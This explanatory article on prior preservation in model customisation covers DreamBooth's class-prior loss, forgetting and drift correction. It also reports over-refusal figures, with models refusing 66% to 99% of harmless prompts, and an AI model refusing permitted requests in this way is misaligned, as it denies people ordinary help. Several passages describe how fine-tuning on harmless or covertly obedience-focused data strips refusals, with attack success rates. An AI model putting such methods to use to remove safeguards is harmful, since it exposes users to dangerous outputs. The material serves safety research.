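# Prior preservation in model customisation and what it offers for keeping models aligned

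## What customisation changes and what can be lost

Customisation means training a finished AI model further on data that a user or company supplies. The aim may be to teach it a subject (such as what one particular dog looks like), a style, a task, or a field such as insurance law. The usual method is fine-tuning, which starts from the finished model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and continues training on the new examples. The model gets better at the new job but can get worse at things the new examples don't cover, such as refusing dangerous requests. Prior preservation is a family of techniques for limiting such losses. The "prior" is what the model would have produced for a given prompt before customisation. These techniques often keep a frozen copy of the model from before customisation, called the reference model, and train the customised model to stay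 close to it.

### How fine-tuning works

A language model takes a text as input and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Fine-tuning uses a loss to measure how poorly those probabilities match the new data. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token. A correct token given a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one given 0.01 adds about 4.6. The training program then computes the gradient, which measures how quickly the loss would change if each weight increased slightly. It moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with the next batch of examples.

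Suppose there are $m$ training conversations, each with a system prompt $s_i$ (the deployer's standing instructions), a user message $u_i$ and a wanted answer $a_i$. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the goal of fine-tuning as

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\,(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the starting weights and $\Delta\theta$ for the change. The sum runs over the new examples and nothing else. No term puts a price on changing how the model answers any other prompt, so old behaviour survives only where the steps happen not to disturb it.

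Full fine-tuning changes every weight. A very common alternative that trains far fewer weights is LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). A layer of the model multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. LoRA freezes $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices beside it, $B$ (size $d \times r$) and $A$ (size $r \times k$), so that the layer's output becomes $W_0x + BAx$. With $d = k = 4{,}096$ and $r = 8$, the two trained matrices hold 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W_0$. $B$ starts at zero, so the customised model is initially identical to the original. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each customised version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

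LoRA keeps the original weights frozen, so removing $BA$ restores the original model. LoRA also restricts the form of the change, but while $BA$ is in place, it can alter the layer's output for any input, whether a request for malware or a question like those in the training data.

### Alignment comes late in training

Developers usually train a language model in two stages before anyone customises it. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. A model that has only been pretrained continues text, but does not reliably follow instructions or decline harmful ones. Developers add these behaviours through instruction tuning (fine-tuning on sample instructions with good answers) and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kind of answer that human raters prefer. Meta trained Llama-2-7b-Chat to refuse harmful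 requests in this way. Both this second stage and later customisation update the model with gradient steps on a comparatively small dataset, so customisation can undo the refusals.

Alignment, or behaviour in line with what people value and intend, covers more than refusals. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) treat it as a set of skills, including refusal, medical accuracy and factual correctness, each of which can degrade separately. They measure the damage to a skill by the KL divergence between the old model's answers and the new model's, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Treating this divergence as the damage assumes that the old model was already perfect at the skill. They measure it on prompts that call on the skill, which may look nothing like the customisation data. For example, a model can answer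 insurance questions almost as it did before customisation but respond very differently to requests for malware.

### Forgetting and drift

Researchers have known since at least 1989 that neural networks lose old skills when they learn new ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) define it as the abrupt loss of knowledge of task A as a network learns task B, and explain that it happens because training on B changes weights that were important for A. In one of their experiments, a network learned to recognise handwritten digits with their pixels scrambled in one fixed pattern, then digits scrambled in a different pattern. Training on the later patterns with plain gradient descent sharply reduced performance on the earlier ones, and more training reduced it further.

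The network forgot A even though it had enough capacity for both tasks. In a large network, many weight settings do equally well on B, and some of them probably lie close to the old solution for A. Interleaving data from both tasks avoids the forgetting because the weights can then reach a setting that suits both. Ordinary fine-tuning uses only data from B, so nothing in the training favours such a setting.

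The word "forgetting" can mislead, because a lower score does not always mean that the knowledge is gone. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) points out that a different prompt or brief training on a few old examples sometimes restores an ability that seemed lost.

Language drift is a related and slower loss. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, chained a French-to-English translation model to an English-to-German one, then trained the pair on the quality of the German alone. The German rose from 16.3 to 24.5 on BLEU, a score for overlap with a reference translation. The intermediate English fell from 27.2 to 12.4, because the reward did not depend on its being good English. The term later spread to image generators. Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022), in *DreamBooth*, found that a model fine-tuned on a few photographs of one dog slowly forgets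 how to draw other dogs. They devised a "prior preservation loss" to counter this, which made the phrase "prior preservation" common.

### Refusals after harmless training

In 2023 Qi and colleagues showed that a model can also lose its tendency to refuse harmful requests this way. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's public service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat on ordinary instruction datasets with no malicious purpose. Two of the datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, pair everyday requests with helpful answers, and a third, LLaVA-Instruct, does the same for questions about images. The team then gave each model 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories that the developers' usage policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that received the worst grade.

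| Model | Harmless dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

These figures come from a single pass over the data, using the officially recommended settings in Llama's case. Higher learning rates (larger steps) and smaller batches generally did more damage, but extra passes did not reliably increase it. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning got past the safeguards more often than other harmful requests.

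Alssum, Itani and colleagues confirmed the finding in *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), as did Guo, Chen and colleagues in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026). In the second paper, training Llama 3.1 8B on 100 harmless examples with a harsher recipe raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 6.2% to 75.4%. Using LoRA does not fully protect against this. *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes a substantial loss of refusals after LoRA training on school mathematics problems, though a smaller one than after training on harmful data.

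Why would mathematics problems do this? Part of the answer lies in the arithmetic of the output layer, which Han, Song and Park set out in *A Deafening Silence* (2026). The layer stores one vector $w_t$ for each token $t$. Multiplying that vector by $h$, the model's internal summary of the text so far, gives the token's score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. When the correct next token is $y$, the gradient for each vector is

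$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t} = (p_t - \mathbf{1}[t = y])\,h$$

where $p_t$ is the token's current probability and the indicator equals 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. A training step pulls the correct token's vector towards $h$ and pushes every other vector away. A token that never occurs in the new data therefore gets pushes and no pulls. Each push is tiny, but Adam, the standard optimiser, divides a step by the typical size of the gradient, so a tiny push that always points the same way becomes a full-sized step.

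Han and colleagues tested how much this matters by freezing parts of models during training on Korean text. Freezing the output vectors with the smallest gradients, mostly those of rare tokens, removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five of six models. But they measured forgetting by how much worse the models predicted English text and code, not by lost refusals. When they trained on Alpaca, an English dataset, instead, freezing the output vectors did little to reduce forgetting, and most of the recoverable loss was in the middle of the network. So the mechanism is real, but it probably explains only a small part of what happened to Qi's models.

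Other explanations concern what refusals share with other model behaviour. According to *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025), information about refusal and hallucination (confident invention) partly overlaps in the same attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text. Fine-tuning on a harmless task dampens the heads involved in hallucination and weakens refusals along with them. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point to the format of the answers. An aligned model tends to answer at length, so examples that require a one-word label produce large gradients, and training on large-gradient examples moved models back towards their pretrained versions.

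Springer and colleagues accept a geometric argument that the first step of harmless training should be safe, but deny that it holds for the whole path. If refusals depend on, say, 100 directions among 8 billion weights, a random step should barely affect them, because the expected overlap is about one eighty-millionth of the step's squared length. But the gradient changes as the weights move, and if the curvature of the new task's loss bends the path towards the sensitive directions, the drift grows at least with the square of training time. The damage grows with the square of the drift, and therefore with the fourth power of time, so doubling the training multiplies the early damage by about 16. The proof assumes this bending, and experiments are needed to tell whether a given dataset causes it.

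Much of a model's tendency to refuse seems to survive customisation. When Guo and colleagues decoded the intermediate layers of a customised model, the signal for refusing still rose as it had before, but the signal for complying rose earlier and higher. Ten safety examples were enough to bring the rate of harmful answers back to zero after a 100-example customisation. The refusal behaviour therefore looks more overridden than erased, at least in the models of 7 to 8 billion weights that they studied.

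### Three kinds of data, two error rates

The examples so far involve harmless data, such as maths problems, customer questions and photographs of a dog. One model could keep the old behaviour while learning the new, and the loss of refusals is a side effect.

Mixed data are harmless data that include some harmful examples, either added maliciously or missed through poor screening. In Alssum and colleagues' mixed data, one example in ten is a harmful request with a compliant answer. Such examples contradict the model's earlier training, so they work directly against a technique that only guards against accidental forgetting.

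Narrow bad data teaches a model one kind of bad behaviour, such as writing code with hidden security holes, but the damage can spread well beyond that subject. This is called emergent misalignment. Datasets can't always be sorted by how they look. Qi and colleagues wrote ten examples that contained no toxic content but trained a model to put obedience first. After ten passes over them, GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to 87.3% of harmful instructions received the worst grade for harmfulness.

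The usual measure of such damage is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully. If testers send 200 harmful requests and the model answers 30 of them harmfully, the rate is 15%. The figure depends on who judges the answers and how strictly. Qi's team counted only answers given the worst of five grades, while Guo's counted any answer that the judging model marked unsafe. Comparisons within one experiment are therefore much more reliable than comparisons across experiments.

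A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so testers also need to measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a computer program. If testers send 200 such requests and the model refuses 40, its over-refusal rate is 20%. Models with similar attack success rates can have very different over-refusal rates. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) compares two safety-training methods with similar attack success rates. On 1,000 harmless prompts, chosen because aligned models tend to refuse them, the model refused 66% after one method and 99% after the other. It already refused 53% without either method, and preserving a prior faithfully also preserves faults like this. A model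 that nobody customises forgets nothing, so testers also have to report performance on the new task alongside both rates.

This evidence suggests that a model can lose its alignment during customisation, just as it can lose other learned behaviour. The same methods may not protect both. Qi and colleagues offered two explanations for their result and did not choose between them. One was catastrophic forgetting, in which case training on examples of the model's old behaviour should preserve refusals as it preserves the model's general concept of a dog. The other was a tension between being helpful and being harmless. If that is right, every helpful answer in the new data slightly weakens the model's tendency to refuse, and a technique built to prevent accidental loss would have to counteract that effect throughout training.

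## Class-prior preservation in image personalisation

Personalisation is customisation that teaches an image generator what one particular subject looks like. A user might want pictures of her own dog on a beach or in a famous painter's style, but no written description is precise enough to single out one dog. DreamBooth, a method Ruiz and colleagues introduced in 2022, fine-tunes the generator on three to five photographs of the subject.

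Training on so few photographs causes language drift. It also makes the model's pictures of the subject less varied, because the model tends to repeat the poses and viewpoints in the photographs, especially after long training. Ruiz and colleagues designed the prior preservation loss to limit both problems. The prior here is only the range of pictures that the original model draws for "a dog".

### How DreamBooth works

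Ruiz and colleagues worked with two diffusion models, Google's Imagen and Stable Diffusion, whose weights are public. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from pictures. Each training step mixes a captioned picture $x$ with random noise $\epsilon$ to make $\alpha_t x + \sigma_t \epsilon$, where a random time $t$ between 0 and 1 sets the proportions $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$. The model receives this noisy picture and $c$, a numerical encoding of the caption, and outputs an estimate of the clean picture. The loss is the squared distance between the estimate and $x$. The trained model can generate a new picture that fits a caption by starting from pure noise and denoising it repeatedly.

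DreamBooth continues this training on two sets of pictures:

1. The user gives all the photographs the same caption, "a [V] dog", where [V] is a rare token that serves as the subject's name.
2. The original model, still frozen, generates about 1,000 pictures from the prompt "a dog", each from fresh noise.
3. The training program updates the model on both sets together, with the photographs under "a [V] dog" and the generated pictures under "a dog".

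An ordinary word such as "special" makes a poor identifier because the model has to unlearn its old meaning first. A random string such as "xxy5syt00" is often no better, since the tokenizer may split it into single letters, which have strong associations of their own. Ruiz and colleagues therefore used rare tokens from the model's vocabulary. For Imagen, they drew at random from tokens of at most three characters in positions 5,000 to 10,000.

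The class noun lets the model use what it has already learned about the class. After training on four frontal photographs of a cat, the model could draw that cat from behind, with consistent markings. Ruiz and colleagues tested the correct class noun, a wrong noun and no noun on five subjects. They measured resemblance to the subject with DINO, an image model that turns each picture into a vector. The score is the average cosine similarity between the vectors of generated and real pictures, so identical pictures would score 1. It was 0.744 with the correct noun, 0.454 with a wrong noun and 0.303 with no noun. Labelling a backpack as a "can" sometimes produced cylindrical backpacks.

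But the noun also exposes the class to damage. Every photograph's caption contains the word "dog", so training on the photographs changes what the model produces for "dog".

### The two-term loss

For one captioned picture, the loss is the squared distance described above, weighted by noise level:

$$\ell(x,c)=w_t\,\lVert f_\theta(z,c)-x\rVert^2$$

Here $z$ is the noisy version of the picture $x$, $f_\theta(z,c)$ is the guess of the model with weights $\theta$, and $w_t$ sets how much each noise level counts. DreamBooth adds a prior term to the usual one for the photographs:

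$$L=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(x_{\text{photo}},c_{\text{photo}})+\lambda\,\ell(x_{\text{prior}},c_{\text{prior}})\big]$$

In the photograph term, $x_{\text{photo}}$ is a photograph of the subject and $c_{\text{photo}}$ encodes "a [V] dog". In the prior term, $x_{\text{prior}}$ is a picture the frozen model generated and $c_{\text{prior}}$ encodes "a dog". Each term has its own draw of noise and time. The weight of the prior term is $\lambda$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pictures, noise and times.

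Ruiz and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$ and about 1,000 training steps, with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ for Imagen and $5\times10^{-6}$ for Stable Diffusion. They trained every layer, which gave the best likeness. Training took about five minutes on one accelerator chip. They found that the prior term allowed longer training without overfitting.

DreamBooth uses the frozen model only to generate the class pictures, and the rest is ordinary training on a fixed dataset. This is a form of self-generated replay, which mixes examples of earlier behaviour, produced by the reference model itself, into the new data. Such training pulls the model's outputs back towards the original distribution, much as a KL penalty does, but only for the prompt "a dog". Laria, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *DriftScope* that DreamBooth with the prior-preservation loss still shifts unrelated concepts.

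Stable Diffusion predicts the added noise rather than the clean picture, and works on a compressed version of the image, but the same two-term loss can be used to fine-tune it. Voetman (2023), in *The Big Data Myth*, gives this version of the loss and applies it to pictures of orchards. He fine-tuned one model on 10 photographs of trees with green apples and another on 10 with red apples, each with 200 generated pictures of "a tree" for the prior term. Apple detectors trained on the models' output had an average precision 0.09 to 0.12 below that of detectors trained on real photographs. The study did not test how well the models still drew other trees, but it shows the method working with a fifth of the usual number of class images and on a kind of scene rather than a single object.

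### Why both aims can be met

A toy version of the problem shows what the prior term does. Suppose a picture is a single number, with the original model's typical dog at 0 and the user's dog at 1. The model outputs $s$ for "a dog" and $s+v$ for "a [V] dog", where $s$ stands for weights that both prompts use and $v$ for weights that matter only when the identifier [V] is present. Both start at 0.

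Without the prior term, the loss is $(s+v-1)^2$. Its slope is $2(s+v-1)$ with respect to both $s$ and $v$, so gradient descent moves them by equal steps until they add up to 1, at $s=v=0.5$. The model then draws the user's dog correctly for "a [V] dog", but its output for "a dog" has also moved halfway towards the user's dog. Many other pairs, including $s=0$, $v=1$, would have fitted the photographs equally well, but the loss does not favour them.

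With the prior term, the loss becomes

$$(s+v-1)^2+\lambda s^2$$

For any positive $\lambda$, this is zero only at $s=0$ and $v=1$, where the model draws the user's dog when the identifier is present and an ordinary dog when it is not. At the start of training, the model still matches its own samples, so the prior term has no effect and training on the photographs moves $s$ and $v$ together. With $\lambda=1$ and small steps, $s$ rises to about 0.27 before returning to 0, so stopping early would leave some drift even with the prior term.

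The identifier makes this solution possible. If the user captioned the photographs "a dog", there would be no $v$, and the loss would be $(s-1)^2+\lambda s^2$. Its minimum is at $s=1/(1+\lambda)$, which is 0.5 when $\lambda=1$, halfway between an ordinary dog and the user's. A larger $\lambda$ would preserve the class better, but only by losing more of the subject.

The same condition applies to refusals. When customisation data include compliant answers to harmful requests, replaying refusals trains the model to both refuse and comply on the same prompts, which can at best produce a compromise.

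### What the prior term changed

Real networks do not separate as neatly as $s$ and $v$, so the prior term will probably reduce the likeness somewhat. Ruiz and colleagues measured this effect by fine-tuning Imagen on 15 subjects with and without the term.

| Measure | Better if | Without prior term | With prior term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior collapse (PRES) | lower | 0.664 | 0.493 |
| Diversity (DIV) | higher | 0.371 | 0.391 |
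| Subject fidelity (DINO) | higher | 0.712 | 0.684 |
| Subject fidelity (CLIP-I) | higher | 0.828 | 0.815 |
| Prompt fidelity (CLIP-T) | higher | 0.306 | 0.308 |

PRES is the DINO similarity between generated pictures of random members of the class and real photographs of the subject. It rises when every generated dog starts to look like the user's dog. DIV compares pictures of the subject generated from the same prompt, using LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two pictures look. CLIP-I is like the DINO score, but uses vectors from CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP-T compares the CLIP vector of each picture with that of its prompt.

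Without the prior term, pictures of an ordinary dog resembled the subject almost as closely as pictures meant to show the subject, with similarity scores of 0.664 and 0.712. The prior term widened the gap from 0.048 to 0.191. This comparison is rough because the two scores come from different prompts, but it agrees with the sample pictures. The prompt "a dog" produced the user's dog after training without the prior term and a variety of dogs after training with it.

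It is harder to judge how complete the protection was. Any two dogs look somewhat alike, and the comparison has no row for the original model, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 0.493 is due to drift. The gain in diversity is small.

The prior term also seems to reduce likeness only slightly. It lowered the DINO score by 0.028. By comparison, DreamBooth beat an earlier method, Textual Inversion, by about 0.1 on DINO, and people preferred DreamBooth's likenesses 68% of the time against 22%. However, DINO scores correlate only moderately with people's preferences (0.32).

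### Why the class pictures come from the model itself

A user could download photographs of dogs instead of generating them. In the toy example, suppose these photographs centre on $g$ rather than 0. The prior term becomes $\lambda(s-g)^2$, and the loss is zero at $s=g$ and $v=1-g$. The model still learns the subject, but its output for "a dog" moves from 0 to $g$. Using the model's own pictures keeps $g$ at or near 0, because the prior is by definition what the model already produces.

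Ulusan and Kiefer (2025), in *Generating Synthetic Data via Augmentations for Improved Facial Resemblance*, saw an extreme version of this. They were personalising a version of SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model, to make professional portraits from people's snapshots. Instead of generated class pictures, they tried two collections of Flickr photographs, one with 1,208 pictures of people in suits. After only a few training steps, the model could no longer draw "a man" or "a woman" properly, and its images took on a purple tint. With further training, it either produced deformed shapes or overfitted the subject's photographs.

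Ulusan and Kiefer blame the mismatch between the photograph collections and the model's existing representation of a man or a woman. Their program had cropped every picture to put the face at the same height, and a high learning rate made the problem worse. They support the finding with sample pictures rather than scores, and they chose settings that favour facial likeness over flexibility. The result shows that outside photographs can destroy a class prior, but it does not establish how often this happens.

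Real photographs worked much better for Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion*. Their method, Custom Diffusion, trains the identifier and about 3% of Stable Diffusion's weights, in the layers where text influences the picture. When they trained the model only on images of a moongate, a circular gateway in a garden wall, it drew moongate-like pictures for "photo of a moon". To prevent this, they added 200 real images from LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, choosing ones whose captions closely resembled the subject's.

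They then compared using real images, generated images or none. They measured the results with KID, a distance between the model's pictures and 500 real photographs of similar things.

| Model | Class images | KID (×1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion | – | 22.27 |
| Custom Diffusion | real | 20.96 |
| Custom Diffusion | none | 32.64 |
| Custom Diffusion | generated | 34.70 |
| DreamBooth | generated | 32.53 |

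On this measure, generated class images did slightly worse than no class images, which seems to contradict DreamBooth's premise. This is partly because KID measures closeness to real photographs, not to the original model. The 500 test photographs also came from LAION-400M, which gives an advantage to models trained on images from that source. A model that had preserved its prior perfectly would score 22.27, so the 20.96 with real images is, if anything, a sign that the model moved slightly towards the photographs.

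The generated images still do worse, because 34.70 is much further from 22.27. Kumari and colleagues could see the change in the pictures, where "a dog" came out with oversaturated colours. They suggest that their high learning rate was responsible. They ran DreamBooth at one-eightieth of that rate and it scored almost as badly, but it also trained for ten times as many steps, so the comparison does not isolate the learning rate. They later switched to generated images themselves for a larger set of 101 subjects.

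The two studies differ in the model, the weights trained, the learning rate and the subjects, so they don't settle which source of class pictures is better. Their results are compatible if preservation depends on how close the class pictures are to what the model has already learned about the class. Web images matched by caption resemble Stable Diffusion's training data, while uniformly cropped Flickr portraits do not. Generated pictures avoid the need to find a matching collection, but they don't guarantee preservation when training is fast or long.

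### What the prior term costs

Zeng, Suganuma and Okatani (2024) report in *An Improved Method for Personalizing Diffusion Models* that generating 1,000 class pictures can take longer than the training itself and can double or triple the total time. They also found that the prior term can make ordinary members of the class look worse. When they personalised Stable Diffusion on particular cats, the prompt "a photo of cat" produced blurrier and less realistic cats after 200 steps with DreamBooth than with their own method, which has no prior term. A plausible cause is that the generated pictures contain the model's flaws, and training on them reinforces those flaws. The evidence is a handful of examples, and Zeng and colleagues note that the problem appears only with some datasets.

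Their alternative has two stages. They first train only the vector for a new word placed before the class noun, for about 100 steps, with the rest of the model frozen. They then freeze that vector and fine-tune the image model without a prior term. It does best after 200 to 400 steps, compared with 400 to 800 for DreamBooth. It also gave a better likeness on varied prompts, with a DINO score of 0.629 to DreamBooth's 0.540.

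The toy example suggests why this could reduce forgetting. The first stage moves only $v$. If $v$ reaches 0.6, the second stage has to close the remaining gap of 0.4, and if $s$ and $v$ share it equally, "a dog" drifts by 0.2 instead of 0.5. Zeng and colleagues go further and say that forgetting does not occur with so few updates. They support this with sample pictures and report no measure like the PRES score, so the claim goes beyond their evidence.

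Some later work omits the prior term. *ReGain* (2026) studies a distortion that arises when a model learns a subject from another customised model's pictures of it. In a test on one dog, adding the prior term did not remove the distortion, so *ReGain* kept the simpler training without it. The term protects the meaning of the class noun, so there was little reason to expect it to repair faults in the pictures of the subject.

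### Extending the loss to autoregressive models

Some image generators are autoregressive models rather than diffusion models. They represent a picture as a sequence of tokens and predict them one at a time, as language models do with text. DreamBooth transfers poorly to them. *Proxy-Tuning* (2025) reports that LoRA training captured the subject's appearance poorly, while full fine-tuning made pictures match their prompts less closely and damaged the model's original abilities.

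Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CoAR*, freeze all the original weights and instead train a few extra vectors. They insert one vector among the text tokens and one before the image tokens in each of the model's first nine layers, which comes to about 73,000 trainable numbers in a model of 7 billion. Their version of the prior term uses only six to eight class pictures from the original model:

$$L_{\text{prior}}=\lambda_1 L_{\text{token}}+\lambda_2 D_{KL}\big(p_{\text{frozen}}\,\|\,p_{\text{current}}\big)$$

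$L_{\text{token}}$ is the negative log-probability of each token in the generated class pictures, so it serves the same purpose as DreamBooth's prior term. The KL term compares the frozen model's probabilities for every possible next token, $p_{\text{frozen}}$, with those of the model being trained, $p_{\text{current}}$. A generated picture records only the token that the frozen model sampled at each position, while the KL term also takes into account how likely the alternatives were. This provides far more information per picture for training, which may be why so few pictures are enough. Wu and colleagues set $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to 0.5 and multiply the whole prior term by 0.01.

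Adding this term raised the DINO score from 0.661 to 0.690, whereas DreamBooth's prior term had lowered it. Prompt fidelity, measured by CLIP-T, fell from 0.310 to 0.297. Adding a further term, which keeps the new image vectors close to the model's average internal representation of the subject, then raised DINO to 0.723 and CLIP-T to 0.318.

These numbers come from pictures of the subject, not of ordinary dogs, so we can't use them to judge whether the class prior survived. The prior was at little risk in this design, because the original weights never change and removing the added vectors restores the original model exactly. The prior term limits how much the added image vectors change pictures of the class while they are in use, and its measured benefit was a better likeness of the subject.

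## What rehearsing one class leaves unprotected

DreamBooth's prior term rehearses a single prompt, such as "a dog". An image generator can also draw forests, aircraft, faces and thousands of other things, and training on one dog's photographs may change how it draws any of them. Laria, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Open-World Forgetting in Generative Image Model Customization*, call this open-world forgetting. In older studies of forgetting, researchers could retest a network on every class it had learned. A model trained on a large part of the web has no fixed list of classes, so researchers have to sample its abilities and look for damage.

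Safety behaviour also goes unrehearsed. Developers train some image models not to produce nudity or violence, and a customised model can lose this suppression just as it can lose the ability to depict forests.

### Measuring the damage elsewhere

Laria and colleagues customised Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ten subjects, including a lamp, a cat, a lighthouse and two people, using about five photographs of each. They made ten models with DreamBooth and ten with Custom Diffusion. All twenty used the prior-preservation term, with 200 generated class pictures and a weight of 1.

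They then gave the original and customised models 10,000 prompts written by Stable Diffusion users, most of them unrelated to the ten subjects. Each pair of pictures started from the same noise, so an unchanged model would have reproduced the original's picture exactly. Many of the DreamBooth models' pictures differed only in colour or detail, but a long tail differed much more. In the worst cases the content, colours and layout all changed, and the picture no longer fitted the prompt.

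A different picture isn't necessarily a worse one, so the team also tested whether the models still knew what things look like. They used zero-shot classification, which means sorting photographs into classes without any training on labelled examples. A diffusion model can do this because it removes noise from a photograph of a cow more accurately when the caption is "cow" than when it is "horse". The test adds noise $\epsilon$ to a photograph to get $x_t$, has the model predict that noise under each candidate caption $c$, and picks the caption with the smallest average error:

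$$\hat c=\arg\min_{c}\ \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)\rVert^2$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the noise prediction of the model with weights $\theta$. Customising with DreamBooth lowered average accuracy on all seven test sets, and by more than 4 points on four of them. On CIFAR10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles, it fell from 81.6% to 75.9%. These models used LoRA. Full fine-tuning lowered CIFAR10 accuracy further, to 69.9%.

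Single classes fared much worse. On a set of 102 kinds of flower, the worst-hit class lost 64 points, and in another test a vacuum cleaner was mistaken for a microwave, a drill or a laptop. These worst cases probably exaggerate the damage. The flower test had only five photographs per class, so each mistake lowered a class's score by 20 points, and the worst result among 102 such classes partly reflects bad luck. CIFAR10 had 50 photographs per class, so its worst drop of 32.4 points is more reliable, and it is still a large loss given that the model had only learned to draw one particular lamp.

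Laria and colleagues found that pictures generated from near-synonyms of each class noun, such as "hound" and "puppy" for "dog", had changed more than pictures for unrelated prompts. Rehearsing "dog" evidently did not fully protect even words with nearly the same meaning.

Laria and colleagues found less damage on average in their 2026 follow-up, *DriftScope*. They applied DreamBooth with its prior term to Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and 3.5, again on ten subjects. This time they generated 240 pictures of each class, averaged the pictures' CLIP vectors, and assigned each test photograph to the class with the nearest average. Mean accuracy on CIFAR10 and the flowers changed by between −2.9 and +1.0 points. But the standard deviation across subjects was between 5.7 and 12.2 points, so some customisations did substantial damage while others raised the score. KID between the original and customised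 models' pictures stayed low throughout.

The two studies' scores are not comparable. The newer test only requires a model's pictures of a class to be recognisable on average, which is probably easier than predicting noise accurately under every caption. Both studies suggest that a model can score well on average despite serious losses in particular areas.

### Why protecting one class may not protect another

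The toy model of DreamBooth shows how this can happen. Its output was $s$ for "a dog" and $s+v$ for "a [V] dog", and $v$ had an effect only when the identifier [V] was in the prompt. Few weights in a real network are that specialised, so suppose the output for "a forest", which nobody rehearses, is $0.3v$.

Without the prior term, training stops at $s=v=0.5$, and the forest moves from 0 to 0.15. With it, training ends at $s=0$ and $v=1$, and the forest moves to 0.30. The prior term protects the dog, but the model now learns the subject entirely through $v$, which doubles the damage to the forest.

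The prior term can also help other prompts. If the forest output is $as+bv$, with $a$ and $b$ both positive, it moves by $(a+b)/2$ without the prior term and by $b$ with it. The term therefore helps whenever $a$ is larger than $b$, meaning that the forest output depends more on the weights it shares with ordinary dogs than on the weights that encode the new subject.

That seems to be the more common case. When Laria and colleagues trained DreamBooth without any class pictures, CIFAR10 accuracy averaged 63.2%, against 75.9% with 200 pictures and 81.6% for the original model. Rehearsing one class thus prevented about two-thirds of the loss across ten classes. But increasing the number of pictures of that class from 50 to 2,000 raised accuracy only from 76.1% to 77.1%. The toy model behaves the same way, because extra pictures of dogs hold $s$ at 0 more firmly but leave $v$ free to move.

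### Matching the frozen model's predictions

Laria and colleagues reduced the remaining damage with a small change to the loss, which they call drift correction. DreamBooth's prior term, in its noise-predicting form, adds noise to a generated class picture and trains the model to predict that noise. Drift correction uses the same noisy picture $z$ and class caption $c$, but trains the model to predict whatever noise the frozen original predicts:

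$$\text{prior term: } \lambda\,\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z,c)\rVert^2 \qquad \text{drift correction: } \lambda\,\lVert \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z,c)\rVert^2$$

The frozen model has weights $\theta^*$. This is a form of output matching, which in language models compares probabilities for the next token.

The choice of target matters because no model can predict random noise perfectly. Under the prior term, even an unchanged model has a positive loss and gets small, random updates. A model that memorises the 200 class pictures can also lower its loss by moving away from the original model. Under drift correction, an unchanged model has a loss of exactly zero, so the term has no effect until the model's predictions change, and then it pushes them back towards the original ones.

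The table shows average accuracy in per cent for the original model, DreamBooth with its prior term, and DreamBooth with both its prior term and drift correction. The drop for the worst class is in brackets.

| Test set | Original | DreamBooth | With drift correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 81.6 | 75.9 (32.4) | 81.0 (14.0) |
| STL10 | 93.0 | 91.3 (18.6) | 93.4 (4.4) |
| Flowers | 50.0 | 46.6 (64.0) | 49.3 (42.0) |
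| Pets | 86.9 | 82.6 (36.4) | 86.6 (17.1) |
| ObjectNet | 28.5 | 25.3 (56.0) | 27.7 (42.0) |
| Food | 71.1 | 65.5 (56.0) | 69.1 (44.0) |
| Aircraft | 23.4 | 19.4 (58.0) | 21.4 (48.0) |

Drift correction brought average accuracy to within a point of the original on five of the seven sets and within about two points on the others. It worked almost as well without the prior term, reaching 80.6% on CIFAR10. Likeness to the subject stayed about the same (the DINO score went from 0.424 to 0.428), and the match between picture and prompt fell only slightly, from 0.790 to 0.780.

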